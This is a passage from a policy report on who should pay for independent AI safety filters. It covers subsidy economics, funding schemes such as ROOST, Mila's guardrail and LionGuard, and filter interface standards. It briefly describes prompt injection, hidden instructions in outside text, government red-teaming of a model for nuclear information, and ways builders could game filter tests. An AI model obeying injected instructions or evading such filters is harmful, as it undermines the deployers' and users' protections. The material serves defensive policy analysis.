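| Virtue AI | Fortinet, a security company | August 2026 | – |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey, a legal AI company | September 2026 | – |
| Pillar Security | Vanta, a compliance company | November 2026 | – |

Eight of the deals that Forrester lists, including Palo Alto Networks' $650 million purchase of Protect AI, total about $2.6 billion. That figure covers more than filters, because many of the start-ups also test models or monitor how employees use AI. According to Help Net Security's *Fortinet expands AI security portfolio with Virtue AI acquisition*, the research firm Gartner expects spending on products that secure AI systems and agents to grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $16.4 billion by 2030. This forecast also covers more than filters.

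These sums are strong evidence that someone will pay for filters, but weaker evidence that companies will pay for every kind. In its report on the Lakera deal, SecurityWeek said that Lakera's products guard against data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Both can cost the deployer money directly. Some commercial filters, including Virtue AI's, also block harmful content, but a business has more reason to pay to protect its own data than to protect other people from what its chatbot writes.

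The purchases also show that a builder's independence can be temporary. Most of the buyers sell security products rather than leading base models, so the filters remain independent of the main developers. But OpenAI agreed to buy a start-up that tests AI systems for security problems (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026), which advised Virtue AI on its sale to Fortinet, says it had also recently represented Virtue AI in an "acqui-hire" by Meta, a deal in which the buyer mainly wants the staff. A grant to an independent start-up could therefore end up funding a team at Meta. A funder can reduce this risk by requiring the builder to publish the filter and its training labels, which a later buyer could not take back.

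### What a subsidy would add

The additionality of a subsidy is the protection that would not exist without it. In an invented example, a filter costs $5 million to build and 1,000 deployers could use it. Each would gain $2,000 from fewer embarrassing failures and spare other people $10,000 of harm.

In the simplest form of the externality argument, the deployers would together pay at most $2 million for a filter that costs $5 million to build, so no company would build it. The filter's total value is $12 million, so a government that paid for it would create a net benefit of $7 million.

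Now suppose that a free filter from a model developer already provides 80% of that benefit. The new filter adds only $2.4 million and still costs $5 million, so the subsidy loses $2.6 million. In general, if *N* deployers each gain *v* and spare others *e*, existing filters provide a fraction *f* of the benefit, and the new filter costs *C*, then:

net benefit = *N*(*v* + *e*)(1 − *f*) − *C*

| Share of the benefit that free filters already provide | Value the new filter adds | Net benefit after the $5 million cost |
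|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12 million | $7 million |
| 50% | $6 million | $1 million |
| 80% | $2.4 million | −$2.6 million |

The subsidy breaks even when existing filters provide about 58% of the benefit. The result also depends heavily on the harm to outsiders, which is the hardest number to estimate. If each deployer spared other people $50,000 of harm instead of $10,000, the remaining 20% of the benefit would be worth $10.4 million and the subsidy would pay for itself again.

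An average of 80% can also include people who get no protection. For example, the free filter might work perfectly for 800 deployers and fail completely for 200 whose users write in Thai or Khmer. Building a new filter for those 200 would still cost more than the $2.4 million it would be worth. But spending $500,000 on training data in those languages for the free filter would leave a net benefit of $1.9 million if it worked. Filling gaps in existing filters may often be a better use of public money than building new ones.

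A funder also has to guess what companies will do next. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, has bought Chatterbox Labs, a maker of filters that work with any model. Red Hat says in its FAQ about the deal that it plans to make the technology available to the wider community over time. A government that paid for a similar filter today might get very little for its money if Red Hat released a good one next year.

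Deployers may not use a filter even if they get it for free, because it costs money to run. Suppose running the filter costs a deployer $3,000 in computing power and the deployer gains only $2,000 from it. A sensible deployer will leave it off, although it would spare other people $10,000 of harm. Paying to build the filter doesn't change this, so the government would also have to help with the running costs or require deployers to use a filter.

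### Will companies take less care?

People with insurance sometimes take less care because someone else will pay if things go wrong. Economists call this moral hazard. A developer might spend less on safety training if it knew a public filter would catch its model's mistakes. A deployer might launch a medical chatbot it would otherwise consider too dangerous.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe something close to this. In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings a base model to a safety level *β*₀, and a deployer then improves the finished product to *β*₁. The product earns revenue of *rβ*₁, and the developer receives a share *δ* of it. Their profits are:

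developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

deployer: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of safety work costs more than the last. If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the two companies split revenue equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, just below its existing level of 0.5. The developer can now skip safety work entirely, because it knows the deployer must reach 0.49 anyway. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the deployer's profit almost disappears. With a weaker requirement of 0.4, safety falls to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on deployers will have this effect whenever the two companies share revenue and have costs of this kind.

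Requirements on both companies can avoid the problem. If the base model must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company makes a profit of 0.25, which is more than either made without regulation. They couldn't have reached this outcome by an informal agreement, because the deployer would have saved money by stopping before the product reached 1.

A subsidy gives companies a filter without requiring them to meet a safety standard, and this changes the result. In this model, if a free filter adds a fixed amount of safety to the product, neither company changes its effort, because an extra unit of safety earns the same revenue however safe the product already is. The backfiring comes from the guarantee that the product will reach a certain level of safety. A law that made deployers meet a weak standard would be much closer to what Laufer and colleagues describe,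 with or without a public filter.

Tsoy's model gives a different answer because each extra unit of safety is worth less than the one before. Accidents cost a deployer *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β* for each unit it produces. Here *k* is the deployer's own safety work, *n*^*ρ* is the useful part of the developer's, *b* measures how much accidents cost the deployer, and *β* measures how quickly safety work reduces them. (This *β* has nothing to do with the safety levels above.) The deployer has a target level, *k*ₘ, and pays for whatever the developer has not supplied:

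*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*)

Suppose the deployer wants 10 units of safety and the developer supplies 4, so the deployer pays for the other 6. If a free filter supplies 3 units of the same kind, the deployer cuts its own contribution to 3 and the total stays at 10. The deployer saves money, but its users are no safer. This follows the same logic as Tsoy's result that subsidies to the developer raise total safety only when deployers have stopped spending on safety themselves.

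Tsoy found no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Neither model includes a filter or has been tested against data from real companies. A real filter may catch things that a deployer's own work would miss, and so replace less of that work. But the models suggest that a subsidy is least likely to be wasted where deployers currently spend nothing on preventing a harm because they don't pay for the harm, since they then have no spending to cut.

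The effect would also have to be large to make users worse off than with no filter. If a filter catches 90% of harmful answers, the base model would have to produce ten times as many before the same number reached users. A developer is unlikely to let its safety training weaken that much. A deployer could more easily produce the same result by offering a risky product to ten times as many people.

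### Who is responsible when the filter fails?

Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take a fatal dose of a painkiller, and a government-funded filter lets the answer through. The hospital says it used the filter the government recommended, and the developer says it relied on the hospital to filter answers. The nonprofit that built the filter has very little money. The patient's family may therefore struggle to find anyone to sue.

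Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating safety as a shared responsibility must not weaken the accountability of leading developers. Tsoy's model shows why this matters for deployers as well. The deployer's target level of safety depends on *b*, the cost of accidents:

*k*ₘ = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

In this formula, *A* measures how strongly higher costs reduce the deployer's profits and *λ* is the price of safety work. If courts accepted the use of a public filter as a defence, accidents would cost deployers less. With *β* equal to 1, halving *b* reduces the target by about 29%, so a deployer that wanted 10 units of safety would want only about 7. The legal defence could then leave users less safe than before, even if the free filter supplied 3 units, because the deployer would count those units towards its lower target.

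A government could avoid this by stating that using a subsidised filter does not reduce anyone's liability. That would be fair to patients, but it might discourage small deployers, who would bear the risk of a filter they had not built and could not inspect. Publishing the filter's error rates would help, because a hospital could then see that the filter works badly on questions about medicines. François and colleagues make a related argument for open tools, which others can inspect.

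### Other ways to spend the money

Rehse and Valet would rather pay for safer base models. They argue that guardrails, careful training data and further training cannot fully make up for the weaknesses of the underlying technology. A language model that cannot reliably tell true statements from false ones will still produce falsehoods, and a small filter may not recognise them either. They propose that the EU reward developers who reach set safety targets. But nobody knows when, or whether, the breakthroughs they want will arrive, whereas a deployer can add a filter to a model it already uses.

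Another option is to pay for better ways of testing AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists' memo argues that private companies are likely to neglect research on evaluating models, because much of it is expensive and earns little in the short term. It suggests that a fellowship for early-career researchers in AI security and reliability could begin as a pilot costing $5–10 million, about as much as the filter in the example above.

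A funder should probably do some testing before making any large payment for a filter. Suppose it thinks free filters are equally likely to provide 40% or 80% of the possible benefit. In the example above, a new filter would produce a net gain of $2.2 million if the figure is 40% and a net loss of $2.6 million if it is 80%. That is an average loss of $200,000, so without more information the funder should not build the filter. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would build only in the 40% case, for an average gain of $1.1 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $1.1 million for a reliable test.

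Governments could also require safety measures without paying for them. In Tsoy's model, fines and audits raise safety spending, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. Requirements have an advantage when companies are racing each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. A free filter does not reduce the loss of customers from a delay, but a rule that binds both companies removes the more cautious company's disadvantage.

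Insurers could also encourage safety by charging careless deployers more. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that insurers have struggled to coordinate spending on security. Without coordination, companies whose safety depends on one another are each likely to spend far less than is efficient.

A requirement can also be combined with a subsidy. On its own, a rule that every medical chatbot must have a filter would favour large companies, which can spread the cost over millions of users. A free filter would help a small clinic comply. Even if the filter were free, the deployer that stood to lose $1,000 by running it could leave it off, but the rule would prevent that. The rule would also increase the risk of censorship, especially if only one filter met the requirement.

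## Ways to pay for filters, and what past schemes delivered

A funder can pay for work, which economists call push funding, or for results, which they call pull funding. With a grant, a form of push funding, the funder pays a team in advance and loses the money if the filter turns out badly. With pull funding, the funder promises to pay whoever produces a filter that meets a stated standard, so a builder that fails loses its own money.

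On average the two can cost the same. Suppose a filter costs $5 million to build and a team has a 40% chance of making one that works. A funder that gives grants will spend an average of $12.5 million for each working filter. If it offers a reward instead, the team will enter only if the reward multiplied by its chance of success covers its costs. With *C* as the cost and *p* as the chance of success:

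minimum reward = *C*/*p*

This also comes to $12.5 million, but now the team bears the loss in the 60% of cases where it fails.

Rewards work better than grants when builders know their own chances and the funder doesn't. A team that privately puts its chances at 10% would take a $5 million grant but ignore a $12.5 million reward, because it would need $50 million to make entering worthwhile. But rewards require every team to find $5 million before it earns anything. A university group often can't, and a start-up's investors want a return. If they expect 20%, the minimum reward rises from $12.5 million to $15 million.

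Other instruments change who pays, or when.

| Instrument | Who pays | When | What the money buys | Who loses if the filter fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Government or foundation | In advance | Work | The funder |
| Milestone payment | Government or foundation | After a test | A filter that passes | The builder |
| Advance purchase promise | Usually a government | As deployers adopt the filter | Use of the filter | The builder, even if the filter works but few want it |
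| Pooled industry fund | Developers | Every year | Whatever the fund selects | The contributors, if the fund gives grants |
| Public procurement | A public agency | On delivery or by subscription | A filter for the agency's own services | The supplier, until the agency accepts the filter |
| In-house development | Government | Through salaries | A filter that public staff build | Taxpayers |
| Help in kind | An agency or company | During development | Restricted data, expert labels or staff time | Mostly the builder |

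Advance purchase promises come from medicine. Rehse, Valet and Walter cite the pneumococcal vaccine, for which funders guaranteed a fixed price before a suitable product existed. Filters have no obvious equivalent of a dose, because copying one costs almost nothing, but a government could pay deployers to use them. In the earlier example, a deployer spent $3,000 running a filter that saved it only $2,000. Promising 1,000 such deployers slightly more than $1,000 a year each would give them a reason to switch the filter on, at a total cost of a little over $1 million a year. Someone would have to check on them, because a deployer could collect the money and set the threshold so high that the filter never acted.

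Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, suggests a similar use of the tax system. Businesses that subscribe to AI services with a safety certificate would get a credit of perhaps 10% of what they pay. He also proposes priority in federal procurement for companies that lead on safety, and a tax credit for safety research modelled on the one that drew American drug companies towards rare diseases. Companies may claim the research credit for ordinary product development. Arbel argues that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest credit would be irrational, because developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities. But a company could simply relabel work it would have done anyway. Filters suit such a credit better than safety research in general, because a filter has its own code and staff and an auditor can separate its costs. A tax credit would still do little for a nonprofit builder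 that owes no tax.

Procurement gives a new filter builder its first large customer. A government that buys chatbots for its tax offices can ask for a filter from a separate supplier and write the filter's policy itself, which is reasonable for its own services. But the government's influence over what gets filtered could spread if the supplier then sold the same settings to its other customers as the default.

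A pooled fund would make developers pay without letting each one choose its own supplier. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes one for the outside experts who test AI models. Leading developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to select and pay the assessors. The aim is to avoid a repeat of Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

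For filters, this arrangement would stop a developer from hiring whichever builder was least likely to annoy its customers. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period. Rotation suits inspectors better than filter builders, because a new team would have to start from scratch unless the fund owned the training labels. Contributors could still threaten to stop paying if they disliked the fund's choices. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would need a law.

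### The ZEW milestone scheme

Rehse, Valet and Walter proposed a detailed plan for the EU to use pull funding in AI safety. It would reward safer generative models rather than filters, but much of the design applies to both.

The EU would first announce that it intended to commit a large sum. It would then define a series of milestones with advice from a board of experts. Each milestone would combine a safety measure with a measure of general performance, because a model could otherwise score perfectly on safety by generating nothing. The first developer to reach a milestone would receive a fixed payment, and the others could compete for the next one, which would be harder and pay more. Companies and universities could enter, although the EU might restrict the contest to European institutions or require winners to publish their models.

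To measure safety, one group of people would try to make the model misbehave and another would judge whether it had. Rehse and colleagues expect this to be hard to game if the testers use varied approaches. For general performance, they suggest public blind comparisons, in which people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

Setting the size of the reward is harder, because developers would exaggerate if the EU asked them how much they needed. Under the proposal, developers register in advance, and the EU asks a random sample of them for the smallest reward that would persuade them to compete. It also asks how much they would pay for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Each developer then gets an offer of chips at the price named by another developer with a similar minimum reward, and ideally has to buy them.

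The method assumes that developers with expensive plans both need larger rewards and value chips more highly. A developer that exaggerated its minimum reward would be grouped with them and have to pay too much for its chips. The EU would then use the range of answers to choose a reward large enough to attract several serious competitors. Rehse and colleagues would rather set the reward too high than too low. They accept that developers might misunderstand the survey or collude to push up the reward.

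Chips would be a poor subsidy for filter builders, who may need very few of them. Rehse and colleagues mention non-public data as an alternative, and expert labels would suit filters well. Collusion would also be easier, because perhaps only three or four teams could build a filter for a specialised hazard.

### Adapting the scheme to a filter

Suppose a government offers $10 million for a filter that catches scam messages in Thai. An independent tester writes the test messages and keeps them secret. Builders submit a finished program, and the tester runs it on its own computers so that builders never see the messages. Each builder gets only one or two attempts a year, because builders learn something about the test from every score.

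To pass, the filter might have to catch 90% of the harmful messages while flagging no more than 1% of the harmless ones. Without the second condition, a filter that blocked everything would win. The filter should also have to beat the best free one by a stated margin, or the government could pay $10 million for something deployers already had. The harmful messages should include ones that leading base models write when asked, since the models already refuse the rest.

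The government then holds back part of the money. It pays $6 million when the filter passes and $4 million after a year of real use, if the filter also passes a new secret test based on recent scams. Take a team that has a 50% chance of passing the first test and, if it does, a 75% chance of passing the second:

expected payment = 0.5 × ($6 million + 0.75 × $4 million) = $4.5 million

If the government paid everything at the start, the expected payment would be $5 million, which would just cover the costs of a team that spends $5 million. That team would refuse the delayed version unless the total rose by about $1.1 million, to $11.1 million. In return, the government would pay only $6.7 million for a filter that stops working within a year.

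Neither payment covers the second year. Scammers change their methods, so somebody has to keep updating the filter. The contract could add an annual fee, paid only if the filter passes a new test each year. It could also require the builder to deposit the filter's parameters and training labels with the government, so that another team could take over if the builder closed or was bought by a developer.

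### How the parties could game it

Rehse and colleagues warn that a measure stops being a good one when people are paid to improve their scores on it. For instance, if a test counted forbidden words, a developer could remove those words without removing the harm. Keeping the test secret makes this harder, but a developer can still learn the style of whoever writes it.

The cap on false positives has a loophole. If 1% of harmless messages are questions about whether a suspicious email is a scam, a filter could block all of them and still meet the 1% limit, as long as it blocked no other harmless messages. Yet the people sending them are the ones the filter was supposed to protect. The contract should therefore set a separate cap for each important kind of harmless message.

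During the year of real use, a builder would want to work with deployers whose users rarely try anything harmful. It might also submit a strict version for the test and supply customers with a looser one, which draws fewer complaints. The tester can prevent both by choosing the deployers and testing the version they run.

Once builders have spent their $5 million, a new minister could make the test harder or cancel the reward. Builders who expect this will demand a larger reward or decline to take part. The government can reassure them by fixing the pass mark in the contract and putting the reward money in an account that a third party controls.

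The ZEW contest is open to all. If a contest for filters were too, a large model developer would have a good chance of winning because it has so many real conversations to learn from. The government would then have paid for a filter that might be excellent but was not organisationally independent. Excluding model developers would avoid this, but the winning filter might be weaker.

### ROOST and its corporate partners

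Existing schemes have relied mostly on grants, public salaries and in-kind support. In the table, a dash means the scheme's announcements give no figure.

| Scheme | Main payer | Reported money | Product | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOST | Technology companies and philanthropists | $27–28 million | Moderation tools, and filters from partners | In use |
| Mila's AI Safety Studio | Canadian public funds | – | Suicide-prevention output filter | Test version, July 2026 |
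| LionGuard 2 | Singapore's government | – | Filter for local languages | In use in government |
| Nuclear classifier | Anthropic, with help from a US agency | – | Filter for nuclear weapons conversations | Live on Claude by August 2025 |
| Sampura Research | Philanthropists | $6.5 million, plus $4.2 million pledged | "Judge" that combines people and AI | Planned |

ROOST has the most reported funding of these. Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, while *Launching ROOST*, by its founding president, François, gave the figure as $28 million. Either figure is about $7 million a year, less than the smallest contribution Koivula and Tlaie would ask of one leading developer. The founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, several foundations and Eric Schmidt, Google's former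 chief executive. François is also the lead author of the Mozilla and Columbia report, which provides much of the case for open filters.

Discord had a particular reason to join. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025), it had been a customer of Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' content for abuse. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal, so Discord had to build its own system from scratch.

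ROOST, by contrast, bought the technology of Cove, a start-up that sold moderation software, in July 2025 in order to give it away. ROOST said philanthropic donors and free legal work made the purchase possible. Because Cove had run its product as a hosted service, ROOST spent several months rebuilding it so that other organisations could run it themselves (ROOST, *Coop is now a Digital Public Good*, 2026). The result, Coop, came out in February 2026. Moderators use it to review content that filters have flagged, and it connects to detection tools from Google, OpenAI and Meta.

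Early reports from users are good, though all of them come through ROOST. One organisation with tens of millions of users said switching to Coop cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes a small messaging company that pays $260 a month to use Coop and, in the first two weeks, found 19 threats to child safety that it would otherwise have missed. Funders could buy and release filters in the same way, but probably not the best-known commercial ones. Check Point paid about $300 million for Lakera, eleven times what ROOST raised for four years.

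Most of the filters that ROOST distributes have come from its partners. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, and ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes months of joint technical work before the release. ROOST stresses that nobody can withdraw the model. But the model can go out of date, and the announcement doesn't promise updates. It is also hard to count how many people use the model, because they can download it without telling anyone. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped companies test it at a child-safety hackathon.

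OpenAI kept more control over a later gift, a free classifier it offered in November 2026 for images of child sexual abuse, including images that no hash database contains. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that organisations must apply to OpenAI and show that they can review and report what the classifier finds. That is sensible for such material, but it lets a developer decide who gets the filter. OpenAI also published the classifier's weaknesses, which include poorer results on images of the youngest children.

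Roblox, another founding partner, announced three more models in August 2026. One checks voice chat in 30 languages and catches 61% of violations at a false positive rate of 1%, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*.

The companies that paid gained some influence over ROOST. François announced at the launch that Roblox would co-chair the technical advisory committee. Each company also decides which of its own models to give away, so a developer may share a filter for child abuse images but keep its best cybersecurity filter to itself. The companies didn't get to write content policies, which ROOST leaves to the organisations that use its tools.

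ROOST's staff maintain Coop with help from more than 50 outside contributors. This may not be enough once the initial money runs out in early 2029. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, points to log4j, a free software component with a serious security flaw, as an example of how few people may be looking after code that many companies use. Khan also worries that small organisations lack the expertise to adapt free tools, and suggests that ROOST offer them training or grants. (The outlet that published the article receives money from the Knight Foundation, which also funds ROOST.)

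### Public money in Canada and Singapore

The closest match to the proposal is a publicly funded studio in Montreal that is separate from the model developers. Mila (2025), a nonprofit AI research institute, announced that the studio would build "independent, external" controls for chatbots, using money from the Canadian Institute for Safe AI. Its first goal was a filter to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide. Nine months later, Mila (2026) and ROOST released a test version that needs only text and that anyone can download and use.

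The filter is a modest product so far, a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor and reads one chatbot answer at a time, without the conversation before it. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples. On a smaller set of indirect and coded messages that people wrote by hand, the filter caught about 89% of the harmful ones. The second result is probably the better guide, because the training examples were synthetic too. ROOST says the team still has to test the filter on real chatbot answers.

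Mila consulted clinicians and Canadian suicide helplines, and deployers can set the threshold themselves, so the government seems to have little control over how anyone uses the filter. Mila and ROOST plan versions that read whole conversations and work in more languages. Their announcements don't say who will pay to keep the first version up to date.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built the filter LionGuard 2 with its own staff. It covers English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil, including the local mixture of English with other languages. *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports that the filter beat several commercial and free filters across 17 benchmarks, although GovTech ran the comparison itself. The team published the model and part of the training data, which makes this a good example of public money filling a gap left by larger suppliers.

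The filter was cheap to build because GovTech trained only a small classifier, on top of OpenAI's embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Retraining takes less than two minutes. The main version depends on a model developer's service, even though a government built the filter. GovTech also offers a lighter version that uses a free embedding model from Google, which deployers can run on their own machines.

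GovTech has considerable influence over what gets filtered inside the government. Agencies can reach approved commercial models through a shared platform, and GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reports that those models come with GovTech's Sentinel filters built in. GovTech describes Sentinel, which includes LionGuard, as a service that works with any language model and has adjustable thresholds. Private companies can choose whether to use LionGuard. Maintenance is simpler than at ROOST because the agency that built the filter also needs it every day.

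### Secret knowledge instead of money

Some filters need information that governments do not publish. A private company would struggle to judge which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that Anthropic gave this as the reason for working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons.

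According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts began by trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic kept the findings private. After a year of such testing, the agency listed signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the partners tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts and the agency checked whether its classifications were correct.

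Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones. Anthropic gave its overall accuracy as 96% and said it was already running on Claude conversations. If these figures come from the same 300 or so prompts, only about 70 were harmless. A classifier with a false positive rate of about 4% could still flag none of those 70, and that rate would be far too high for a product with millions of users. Anthropic said early results on real conversations were good, but gave no rate.

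The agency had a lot of influence because its list largely defined what the filter should detect. Few people would object to that when the subject is nuclear weapons. Anthropic runs the filter on its own traffic, so the company pays to maintain it.

The help went to a builder that is not independent, since Anthropic makes both the base model and the filter. Anthropic also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. The government could offer the same list and the same checking to a vetted outside firm. This might be one of the cheapest useful subsidies, because the experts and the information already exist and private money cannot replace them.

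### Newer and larger plans

NDTV Profit reported in August 2026 that Sampura Research, founded by two former Google researchers, planned to build a "judge" that would spot unsafe AI behaviour and could ask a person for help when its AI part was unsure. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving is supporting the work for 18 months. Rishub Jain, one of the founders, had originally asked for a small sum to cover research expenses, and the funder encouraged him to return with a more ambitious plan.

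There is little evidence for the idea so far. In 2024 Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that people and AI together spotted more problems than AI alone, but the advantage was small enough to discourage some of the team. Sampura plans to publish a leaderboard comparing its judge with rival systems, so it would be scoring its own product against its competitors'. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that general benchmarks are much use and wants tests for particular uses, such as in medicine. The judge will keep needing people, unlike a finished classifier, so its backers should expect costs that grow with use after the 18 months end.

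*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes much higher spending, on government-funded companies that would build safeguards for advanced AI and never develop such AI themselves. Charters like those of central banks would protect the companies from political pressure, and they would have the power to block unsafe releases. The post puts the cost at $1–3 billion a year, between the regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (€439.5 million) and that of the US Food and Drug Administration (about $7.2 billion).

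This is one author's estimate, and even the lower end is about 150 times ROOST's annual budget. The post doesn't break the sum down by staff or product. Much of it would fund secure test facilities, certification and research into how models work, so a government could not use it as a budget for filters.

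## What a filter standard would have to specify

Suppose a bank wants to replace the filter on its chatbot. The old filter returns a number between 0 and 1, but the new one writes the word "unsafe", so the bank's engineers have to rewrite the code that acts on the result. The new filter also uses different names for the harms it looks for, so the bank can't easily tell whether it works better. François and colleagues complained about this lack of compatibility. It matters to a funder because a free filter does little good if it is expensive to install.

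### Describing a filter

François and colleagues proposed a template with 16 entries for describing any filter. Six cover its purpose: the type of filter, the risk it addresses, the data it accepts, its languages, the harms it covers, and whether it checks inputs, outputs or whole conversations. Three cover access, including its licence. The rest include the filter's size, its test results, the format of its answers, how much text it can read at once, and whether a deployer can adjust it.

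They filled in the template for the twenty filters mentioned earlier. Only one accepted images, and none accepted audio or video. The table lists eighteen as returning text, two as returning a label and none as returning a score. Two of the twenty included an explanation with their decisions.

The table also shows that builders publish little in a comparable form. The entry for performance contains no error rates. For 16 filters, it cites a paper or a model card (a builder's own summary of a model). The table gives no figure for the maximum input length of nine filters, and for the others the limit ranges from 512 to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

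Some entries are too broad to help a buyer. All twenty filters are listed as both input and output filters, even Prompt Guard, which looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. "Text" covers both a filter that writes one word and one that writes a paragraph, and it doesn't show that Llama Guard can supply a score. The template also has no entry for the version, the date of the last update or the organisation responsible for maintenance, all of which a funder would want to know.

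A better form would cost little to produce. The European Commission already offers developers of general-purpose AI models a standard documentation form, and a funder could require every grantee to complete a similar one for filters.

### What the filter receives

A filter standard would have to specify an interface, which is an agreed format for the information that the deployer's system and the filter exchange. The simplest input is one piece of text, but François and colleagues note that deployers apply some classifiers trained on isolated texts to conversations. A standard should let the deployer send the request, the answer and the earlier conversation together, and label who wrote each part.

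The labels are necessary because much of what a base model reads doesn't come from the user. A shop's chatbot might look up the refund rules in a database or read a web page. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) recommends placing guardrails between the model and every other component, including its memory, because harmful information stored there can affect everything the model does later. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source group in the financial industry, likewise covers the queries that go to a company's databases. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a free filter for AI agents whose developers put tags around outside text during training to stop instructions hidden in that text from steering the filter's analysis.

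Most chatbots display an answer while the base model is still writing it, so an output filter may have to check half a sentence. If an answer begins "You could copy your manager's signature", the next words might be "but that would be forgery". Blocking the answer immediately would stop a harmless reply, but waiting for more text might let the user read a harmful one. The interface should number each piece of the answer, mark the last piece, and allow the filter to return "not yet". The deployer can hold back the most recent words until the filter has checked them. Holding back more words gives the filter more context but makes the user wait longer.

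An AI agent also takes actions by calling other programs, known as tools. Before an agent pays $500 into a new account, the filter needs the name of the tool, the amount, the recipient and the user's original instruction, and it has to return a decision before the money leaves. François and colleagues warn that an action can look harmless and still cause harm. For example, an agent might book a hotel and taxi that take a traveller to an unsafe area late at night. Actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. They therefore call for classifiers that review an agent's whole sequence of actions, which the deployer would have to record and send to the filter.

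### When the text is not enough

A filter cannot judge some requests even if it sees the whole conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants to cause an outbreak. A filter that reads only the text must treat them the same way, because it cannot check whether a user who claims to be a researcher is one.

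Wybitul proposes basing access on facts verified outside the conversation. A classifier would sort each answer into a risk category, and each category would have a published access requirement. In the first version, everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would be open only to members of a suitable institution. An outside company would check the user's work email address and ask an authorised person at the institution to confirm the affiliation.

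The system's response would also depend on the classifier's confidence. If an answer clearly belonged to a restricted category, the system would refuse an unverified user and explain which verification was missing. In a borderline case, it would give the answer and log it for later review. Verified users would get their answers, with logging in the background, but the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

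A filter standard could adopt the separation between the two checks. The filter would report something like "advanced virology, 0.9", and the deployer's own software would look up whether the user may see such material. The filter's builder would never learn the user's name or employer, and the deployer could change the access rule without retraining anything. If a filter needed information about the user, the deployer could send only "institution verified: yes".

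Wybitul's proposal is conceptual, with no experiments. It would shut out a retired biologist, or a student whose college the verification company did not recognise. Wybitul accepts that unequal access is a drawback, along with the loss of privacy and the extra trouble from false positives. A verified researcher could also misuse an answer. Reviewing borderline cases afterwards is reasonable for most subjects, but it is too late if the answer would help someone build a biological weapon.

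Wybitul also suggests a new kind of classifier, made of small specialist modules inside the base model. If the model used its virology module, for example, that would indicate that the answer involved virology. This might avoid the weakness of using a small filter to check a much more capable model, but the classifier, like a probe, would work with only one model.

### What the filter returns

Suppose a hospital and a school use the same filter, and it gives a question about painkiller doses a score of 0.6. The hospital wants to block only items above 0.8, while the school wants to block everything above 0.5. Each can apply its own threshold if the filter returns the score, but not if it returns only "safe" or "unsafe", because the builder has then already chosen the threshold for them.

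A deployer that gets only labels also can't tell which items were close calls, so it can't send those to a slower filter or a human reviewer. It can't see average scores rising, which could be an early sign that users or the base model have changed. The lack of scores makes testing harder too. François and colleagues point out that developers can't calculate average precision, which summarises performance across all thresholds, for Microsoft's Azure API or GPT-4, because neither provides probability scores.

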